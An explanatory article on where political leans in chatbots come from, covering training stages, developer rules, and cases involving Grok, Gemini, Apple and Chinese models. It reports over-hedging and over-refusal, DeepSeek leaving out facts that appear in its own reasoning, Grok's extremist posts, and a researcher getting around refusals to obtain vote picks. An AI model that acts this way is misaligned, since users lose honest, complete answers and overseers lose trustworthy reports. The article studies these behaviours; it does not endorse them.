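# Developer Values and Learned Patterns in Chatbot Answers

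## How a chatbot is trained and where values can enter

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece) that a company has trained to answer questions. Many questions have a factual answer. Others call for a judgment, such as this one from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025): "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A chatbot might say yes or no, or it might lay out the arguments on each side without taking one.

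A chatbot has a lean if its answers consistently tend towards one side of a political or moral dispute. Some people think companies put leans there, largely through human feedback. Others think the models repeat patterns in the human text they learned from. A third view is that feedback adds a lean nobody chose.

Each view is a claim about what happens while a company builds the chatbot. The company works in stages, and different people choose the material at each one, so this section follows the immigration question through the stages in order.

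### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Nobody marks any statement as true or any opinion as sound. If the text reads "The government should cut immigration because", the model learns to predict what writers have tended to put after similar words.

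This stage produces the base model, which continues documents more readily than it answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009. On political topics, a base model tends to adopt whatever voice the opening words suggest. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) prints several continuations from a smaller Llama base model. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege".

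Millions of people wrote the text, most of them with no thought of training a machine, but the developer decides which of it to use. Most developers keep that selection private. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family whose data anyone can inspect. The team built a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion by removing duplicates, adjusting the proportions of the different sources and repeating some of the documents that scored well for quality. They then added a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, including instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A modern base model may therefore already have had some training as an assistant, and its text is not a plain sample of what people write.

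Values can enter through the training text in two ways. The text may contain more or better arguments for one immigration policy than for another. The selection of text may also favor one side. A filter that favors carefully edited prose gives extra weight to the people who write it, and their views on immigration may differ from everyone else's. This can happen even if the engineer who built the filter never thought about immigration.

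### Supervised fine-tuning

Predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from answering a person helpfully, so a developer who wants helpful answers has to train the model to give them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model ought to know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to repeat it as true half the time. The right frequency for a factual error is zero. People don't agree on how often a model should give each answer to the immigration question, but the developer still ends up with a model that answers it in some way.

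Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next word, but now only in examples of questions with good answers. For a question x and an example answer y, training minimizes −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The model thus learns to imitate the examples, so it will tend to survey both sides of a contested question or take a position depending on which the examples do.

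In the early method, people wrote the training examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized sensitive content. The contractors followed detailed instructions to write answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Workers whom a company pays to write or compare answers under its guidelines are called annotators.

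Today language models write most of the examples. Lambert judges that machine-written answers have "largely won" at this stage, because strong models write better answers than most people can produce in quantity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the contents of Olmo 3's SFT set, which has about 2.1 million examples. Much of the set is mathematics, logic puzzles and exercises in following precise instructions, where politics hardly arises. But about 302,000 examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, some of them opinionated. According to Bhatia and colleagues, WildChat derives from users' exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A developer that trains on such answers may adopt another company's decisions about how to handle immigration without making its own.

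### Preference training

Judging which of two answers is better is easier than writing a good one, and preference training relies on this. In the InstructGPT project, annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

People cannot sit beside the model and judge every answer it produces in training, so the developer trains a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. The standard way to get scores out of comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert sets out in full. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

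P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose annotators compare two replies to the immigration question, one a measured survey of the arguments and the other a short case for cuts, and mostly choose the survey. The reward model will learn to score replies like the survey higher, but the data do not record why annotators chose it. They may have preferred its balance, length or courteous tone, or disliked the other reply's conclusion. Any feature that distinguishes chosen replies from rejected ones across many pairs can affect the score.

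The next stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty helps keep the model close to its starting version, so its final answers depend on both the scores and what it already tended to write.

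Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the scores can be computed from the model in training and a frozen copy of it made before preference training. An answer's score measures how much more likely the model in training is to produce it than the frozen copy is. These scores replace the reward model's in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. The comparisons, and who made them, matter as much as they do with a reward model.

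Ouyang and colleagues are unusually open about whose judgments shaped their model. Their annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were each judged by only one of them. The researchers also shaped the judgments by writing the instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers largely determined the subjects through their prompts. The annotators also filled in a form that asked whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or fall back on their own values. The difference could matter a good deal for a reply about immigration, and the reward model cannot distinguish judgments that follow the instructions from those that reflect the annotators'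 own values.

### AI feedback under written rules

Models now do much of this judging instead of people. The change goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how Anthropic, the maker of Claude, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. The company wrote a list of principles and used it twice. First, a model criticized and revised its own answers using the principles, and the revised answers became SFT examples. Then a model received a prompt, two candidate answers and a principle, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. Anthropic used those choices to train a reward model in the usual way. Its stated reasons at the time were that human review exposed workers to disturbing text, took a lot of time and money, and could not keep up as answers grew longer and more complex.

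Cost has since given developers another reason to use AI comparisons in place of human ones. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that AI preference data are much less noisy than human data but much more biased. If forty annotators have different opinions about immigration, those differences will partly cancel out, but a single AI judge with a slight preference will apply it to every pair it compares. That preference may itself come from the judge's pretraining.

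Olmo 3 shows how far automated judgments can replace human ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a preset heuristic produced 125,000 of the pairs in the model's DPO data. For another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from those generated by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining data consists of 10,000 multi-turn conversations, also machine-made. The meaning of RLHF has shifted too. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, it means reinforcement learning against an existing, openly available reward model. The developers took their prompts from a well-known collection of human preferences but did not train on its human judgments.

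According to Lambert, the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside knows what balance they strike between human and AI judgments. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that involves no preferences. In this stage, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. "Human feedback" is too narrow a name for post-training because only some of the signal comes from annotators, and much of it comes from other models, automatic checks and documents.

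The documents matter because companies use them to state what they want. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access Claude models, not for every specialized one. Claude itself uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. Anthropic also uses what it calls character training, which rewards answers that better match a set of traits chosen in advance. Some of the traits are political, including one that begins "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". A short text can thus influence far more comparisons than any annotator could. The finished model may not follow the text closely, and Lambert counts the effort companies put into making it do so among the major unknowns.

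### The system prompt

After training, the company can add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's question, but they don't change its internal numbers. A company that wants its chatbot to give no personal opinion on immigration can add that instruction to the system prompt and remove it the next day.

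The company controls the wording of the system prompt more clearly than it controls any other point of entry, but the prompt's effect is less certain. Anthropic reports that the system prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers on political subjects, but that the method is not foolproof. Pretraining and post-training have already shaped the model, and some of its tendencies may persist despite the instructions.

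### Three origins of a lean

A lean can have three origins. It is an imposed value if the developer chose it and trained or instructed the model to show it, for instance by writing rules that favor open or closed borders and rewarding answers that follow them. It is harder to say whether a lean counts as imposed if the company notices it and leaves it alone. A lean is an inherited pattern if the model learned it from its pretraining text. It is a side effect of feedback if post-training produced it while the developer was aiming at something else.

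The side effect is the least intuitive of these, and InstructGPT gives a harmless example. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and went on to discuss the size and density of the ball. OpenAI had not intended this kind of hedging. Ouyang and colleagues had told annotators to reward humility about what can be known, and suspected that the annotators may have rewarded hedging as a result, which the reward model then learned. A political lean could arise in the same way if, for example, annotators told to reward kindness found one side's arguments kinder.

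A single answer can have all three origins. Suppose a chatbot leans slightly against cutting immigration. Its developer may have applied a rule against demeaning people for where they were born so broadly that it excluded some arguments for cuts. Its pretraining text may have contained more about the benefits of migration than the drawbacks. Its annotators, or the AI judge that replaced them, may have given warm replies higher scores, and replies that were warm towards migrants may have scored well for that reason alone. The three influences can also conflict, so a reply can look neutral because a developer's rule offsets a learned pattern.

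## The case that companies set their chatbots' values

A company writes its chatbot's system prompt, the instructions its annotators follow and the rules for how the model should act. People who think companies impose values on their chatbots point to this control. They argue that the builders have political views and the means to train them into a chatbot, and that the chatbot's answers resemble those views. Conservatives argue this about most American AI companies. Critics of Elon Musk argue it about Grok, which is made by his company xAI (now SpaceXAI) and also answers users on his social network, X.

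### The charge from right and left

US Vice President JD Vance gave the conservative version of this case in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026. He said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He warned that, without accountability to the public, these companies would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat, and every response". As an example, he said that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports these remarks but gives no evidence for the story about Claude.

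The investor Marc Andreessen tests chatbots by asking them to weigh misgendering a person against a nuclear war. "Every time I run the experiment, it wants you to set off a nuke," he said in February 2025.

Conservatives have a better-documented example in Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people after users who asked for historical figures received pictures with the wrong race or sex. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google therefore acknowledged that it had chosen the value behind the images, though it said it had not intended the errors.

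Musk faces the same kind of charge. Four days after Vance's speech, Molloy's *The Right's “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) called Musk "the one guy who's been caught doing it". The subtitle of 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) makes the claim in general terms: "Large language models are reflections of the people who program them." An xAI worker told Business Insider that "we're training the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

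### What OpenAI and Anthropic write about politics

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that are incompatible with a progressive chatbot. OpenAI states in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Under its Model Spec, ChatGPT should be objective by default where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete, and OpenAI describes the aim as helping users explore several perspectives instead of giving them one answer. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* quotes a 2025 version under which the models "must never attempt to steer the user in pursuit of an agenda". In the same version, OpenAI called refusing to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.

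Most of these rules are defaults that users and outside developers can override. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for the strongest case for closing the borders should get it without a rebuttal in every paragraph. The Model Spec also makes exceptions to the balance, directing ChatGPT to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

Anthropic's rules, set out in *Claude's constitution*, are similar. The company asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, to make the best case for most viewpoints on request and generally not to volunteer political opinions. It also asks Claude to be factually accurate on politically sensitive subjects. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to provide one-sided speeches for debaters to practice against.

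A neutrality rule is still a choice by the developer, who has to decide which questions are open. Most people would accept that "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" deserves more than one side, but whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens is partly a matter of evidence, and the company must decide whether to present two sides or give one answer. It must also decide which sides to include. A survey of the two main American parties' positions leaves out open borders, which few politicians in either party support, and may look lopsided to a reader in Denmark or Japan.

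Critics have attacked both companies on this ground. OpenAI's test for bias penalizes ChatGPT for voicing political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side of a contested topic. OpenAI calls this an operational definition, but *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a critique of the test, objects that the company lists behaviors to discourage and never defines bias. Anthropic published its account of Claude's even-handedness in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). One trait that Anthropic rewards in training includes a line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* takes this as a sign that the company is adapting Claude to current political demands.

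That reading may be too strong, since a company could include the line only to correct a lean it had measured. But correcting a lean also means deciding where the answers should end up. On either reading, Anthropic chose the trait and trained Claude towards it, so the trait is an imposed value in the sense relevant to this debate, even if many people approve of it.

### Guidelines for annotators

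Companies write their published rules for the public as well as for training. The instructions they give annotators are usually private, but reporters have obtained them from two companies.

Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, from February 2025, draws on internal xAI documents and on conversations with seven current and former employees. New annotators, whom xAI calls tutors, had to review a training document with instructions to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also contained ten principles for rating Grok's answers, including "Be unbiased", "Uphold freedom of speech" and "Do not moralize, preach, or judge". xAI also listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, including racism, Islamophobia, antisemitism, and political and climate activism.

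The rated examples are more informative than the principles. They show xAI faulting one answer for leaving out a viewpoint and another partly for adding one. In the first, a user asks what the US government is doing about the border crisis, and Grok lists increased patrols, aid to Central America, faster asylum processing and other measures. xAI rated this a violation because the answer implied that the government was doing enough and left out its critics. In the second, a user asks whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answers yes, then adds that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalized groups differently. xAI rated this a violation too, saying that the word "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes".

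xAI's analysts did give a reason for the second rating: the answer asserted a subjective view without evidence. And some of the examples would satisfy a progressive reader. xAI praised a reply that called the "one-drop rule" (the old American doctrine that any African ancestry makes a person black) antiquated and a source of discrimination. On Andreessen's question, xAI wanted an answer that called misgendering hurtful but put nuclear war on a different scale of harm.

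xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe what they want as fairness or lack of bias. xAI told its tutors to reject answers claiming that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not", and OpenAI makes a comparable exception for slavery. The companies differ over where the exceptions begin, so the word "unbiased" in a set of rules reveals little about the answers its writers will reward.

Four workers told Business Insider that the training methods appeared to heavily favor right-wing beliefs. One thought that the training of tutors filtered out colleagues with more left-leaning views. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called the focus on political issues "very normal work". In late 2024, xAI also began a project on "political neutrality". Workers challenged Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity, and trained it to be more open to ideas that others might dismiss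 as conspiracy theories. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, told Wired that models should adapt to the user, which could include a slight bias towards Trump "because he won the popular vote".

The Apple case is less clear. In 2025 Politico compared two sets of guidelines for about 200 annotators in Barcelona who worked on Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI system, for the contractor Transperfect. Apple issued the newer set in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarizes the differences. Apple removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave more attention to answers about Trump's supporters and about Apple itself.

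Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false". Phil Shawe, a co-chief executive of Transperfect, said his company had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. Neither denied the specific edits, and AppleInsider, which thought Politico's report slanted, accepted that Apple updates the guidelines regularly. The denials and Politico's report can both be true, since Politico found no change in how the model should ultimately behave towards Trump, and a longer list of sensitive topics may mean only that annotators check those answers more carefully. The timing suggests a political motive, but nobody has produced a memo that states one, or a comparison of the model's answers before and after March.

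### How xAI changed Grok

For Grok such comparisons do exist, because xAI changed the system prompt repeatedly and people compared the answers.

In a study first presented in January 2024, the researcher David Rozado gave 24 models political orientation tests and found that most of them, including an early version of Grok, were left of center. By then, Musk had spent years attacking what he calls the "woke mind virus".

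In February 2025, users discovered that Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company withdrew the instruction. Fortune (2025) then asked Grok whether Musk spreads misinformation, and it replied, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation."

On May 14, 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team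 to watch Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not made clear whether the same change was responsible.

xAI made the July changes openly. Early that month it added an instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Another new line told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims and apologized on July 12. It attributed the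 posts to outdated code, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo X users' posts, including extremist ones, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. PolitiFact thought that both Grok's instructions and the material it draws on had probably played a part.

Musk personally intervened over one of Grok's answers two days after the Hitler posts. A user had asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it had answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Musk said he would fix this by morning. Afterwards, Grok answered the same question with "low fertility rates", one of Musk's preoccupations.

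A single changed answer could be a fluke, so the New York Times tested Grok on a set of 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, published by The Decoder, explains that reporters submitted the questions through Grok's API, the interface that lets programmers query a model, using system prompts from different dates. By July 11, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly questions about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

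The test is strong evidence of an imposed value, because the reporters varied xAI's instructions and kept the questions the same. It also shows that the instructions were imprecise, since Musk had promised to make Grok less "woke" but a third of the answers shifted in the opposite direction.

xAI still advertised the aim in 2026. A spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". Fox also described a post, shared by Musk, in which someone had asked several chatbots to say yes or no to whether Trump is racist. Grok answered no, and Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini would not give a one-word answer.

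The latest evidence comes from the 2026 midterm elections. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. The prompt ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. Local politics made only some difference. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

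The source of Grok's recommendations is less clear. Grok searched the web before answering, and its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found extra instructions in some of Grok's requests that the person asking could not see. So the lean may come partly from what Grok searches for and which sites it finds, and SpaceXAI could have shaped either without changing the model's opinions. SpaceXAI did not comment in time for the first report.

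OpenAI replied that the test used the API with a prompt that demanded a candidate, and that it did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to choose. But *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh later got around those refusals with simple prompts, and that the recommendations largely matched his earlier results.

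### China's content rules

In China the government sets the values, and developers have to build them in. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply to anyone who offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They must also prevent output that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report it to the authorities.

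A 2024 technical standard, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers should reject a source of training text if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful under the rules. They should keep at least 500 test questions that the model ought to refuse and at least 500 that it ought to answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set also covers China's political system, history and culture, so developers have to train the model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse all political questions.

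*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how models from China and elsewhere responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and contain more errors.

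These figures might also be explained by the training data. Chinese censors have been deleting material from the web for decades, and a model trained on what remained, including state media, might know less about the deleted subjects. Pan and Xu checked this by asking the questions in both Chinese and English. The language made less difference than the model's origin, which would be surprising if the censored Chinese web were the whole cause.

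Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found more direct evidence in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its final answers with the reasoning it wrote first. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was missing from the answer or reworded there. The model tended to drop references to government accountability and to citizens organizing. Gaps in the training text do not explain these omissions, because the model had already written the missing facts in its reasoning. Something in later training taught it to leave them out, and the law gives the developer an obvious reason to train it that way.

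### From proven cases to unexplained leans

Grok and the Chinese models show that a company can impose a political value on a chatbot and that some do. Vance's claim is about different companies, and it requires the further inference that when a chatbot's answers resemble its makers' politics, the makers probably put the resemblance there.

The early Grok is a problem for that step. Musk's chatbot at first leaned left like the others, and it moved right only after xAI had rewritten its instructions several times. If owners' politics generally determined their chatbots' answers, it should have leaned right from the beginning. A lean shared by chatbots whose owners disagree suggests a shared cause. Rozado suggests that other developers trained their models on text written by ChatGPT and that the models picked up its lean, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further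 to the left*. He found no evidence that companies had deliberately built in political preferences, although a questionnaire given to the finished model could hardly have revealed the companies' intentions.

A chatbot can closely match its owner's opinions even if no one told it to. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok 4, when he asked for its view on a controversial subject, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it answered. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called this the real "smoking gun". Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt and thought the behavior was probably unintended. xAI said that the model, when asked for an opinion, reasoned that it was xAI's product and looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt. If xAI's account is right, the match with Musk's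 views was a side effect, at least until the company noticed it.

Vance's story about the security system has the same weakness. If Claude did rewrite the software as he described, Anthropic might have trained it to withhold a person's race and gender in such cases. Or Anthropic might have trained it to avoid discrimination in general, and Claude might have applied that training where nobody at the company wanted it, much as Gemini did with its historical portraits. The rewritten software would look the same in both cases.

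Anthropic argues that publishing its constitution lets people see which of Claude's behaviors are "intended versus unintended". By that standard, a left-leaning answer from Claude or ChatGPT is evidence that the company did not impose the value, because the answer breaks the company's own rules. GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of answers, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of no political bias in any direction. Either OpenAI failed to get the behavior it asked for, or it privately asked for something different.

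The second possibility has some support, since xAI had not announced its instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, and Apple's guidelines became public through a leak. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Business Insider that outsiders know little about how companies such as OpenAI and Meta train their chatbots on polarizing subjects. He thought xAI was the largest company "actively trying to take a political stance", and said he would be surprised if the others gave their annotators comparable instructions. He has not seen the other companies' guidelines, so this is an informed guess. Until more guidelines become public, the view that American labs deliberately chose a progressive lean rests mostly on their employees' politics and the chatbots' answers. Both would look much the same if the models had learned the lean from their training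 text.

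## The case that chatbots repeat patterns in their training text

Another explanation is that chatbots lean left because their training text does. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, it wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics. It attributed this to "the types of training data available on the internet."

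Musk has given the same account of Grok. Critics accuse him more often than any other owner of imposing values on a chatbot, but he blames the web for values that he didn't want Grok to have. In December 2023, after Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist, complained of Grok's "radically left-leaning explanations", Musk replied that the internet "is overrun with woke nonsense", The Independent reported. He has also said that the left produces more text, writing in a post quoted by Social Media Today, "The right doesn't write very much!"

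A model that learns in pretraining to predict what people write also learns how often they write it. If two-thirds of the documents that take a side on immigration limits oppose them, then about two-thirds of the continuations in which a good model takes a side should also oppose them, unless the opening words suggest a particular kind of writer. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

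This explanation is also convenient for a company, since it places the fault elsewhere. Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) said Meta seemed more interested in pleasing the right than in neutrality. Meta could have had a political motive and still been correct about the cause. The larger problem is that Meta offered no evidence and outsiders can't look for any. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Meta did not disclose its main public datasets. The open web is also only part of Llama 4's training text, which includes public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's own chatbot.

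Many researchers hold this view too, often because the models resemble one another. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) tested models on *The Political Compass*, a popular questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, and all of them landed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter. The researchers took the small differences between models as a sign that they all draw on similar, politically tilted text. This would explain why the early Grok leaned left despite its owner's politics. But AI companies also copy one another's methods, and Rozado suggested that some may train on text that ChatGPT wrote. Either cause could make finished models resemble one another, so researchers had to examine the training text itself to tell them apart.

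### Counting left and right in the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content in the public training text of three models: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B. They picked these models because their pretraining corpora (bodies of text) do not overlap. They drew a random sample of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each corpus, leaving out code and mathematics, and then discarded anything not in English. They did the same for Olmo 3's SFT data and used all of its DPO data.

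Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labeled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider loaded terms ("death tax" on the right, "estate tax" on the left), the positions a document took and what it left out. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus.

| Corpus | Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
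|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 93% of the documents in each corpus were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones dealt more with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Part of the imbalance may therefore come from which subjects people write about.

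A left-leaning corpus doesn't show that the model takes after it, so Ceron and colleagues next compared the two issue by issue. They used eight policy issues: a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy, a liberal society (civil rights and protection for minorities), free-market economics, restraint in public spending, law and order, and limits on migration. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. If S documents support it and O oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

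(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favor). In the sample from the Pile, 459 documents supported limits on migration and 533 opposed them, which gives −0.07, close to an even split. For environmental protection the count was 1,061 to 313, or 0.54.

The researchers measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. Models often change their answers when the wording changes, so the researchers used six versions of each statement, including a negated one, and combined each version with 12 different instructions. They collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement, and averaged them into a stance on each issue, again from −1 to 1.

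The stances in the models' answers mostly matched those in their training text. Both favored welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and both opposed free-market economics, spending restraint and limits on migration. Both showed only a weak stance on law and order. Ceron and colleagues measured the match with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no such relation. The Olmo 3 base model's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. The correlation was 0.96 with the SFT data after SFT, and 0.93 with the DPO data after DPO. Falcon2's correlation with its own corpus was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant because many of its answers were unusable.

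Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model already exists by the end of pretraining. This finding is the most direct evidence so far for Meta's claim about left-leaning text.

### How much the correlation proves

Each of these correlations is calculated from eight data points, one per issue. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

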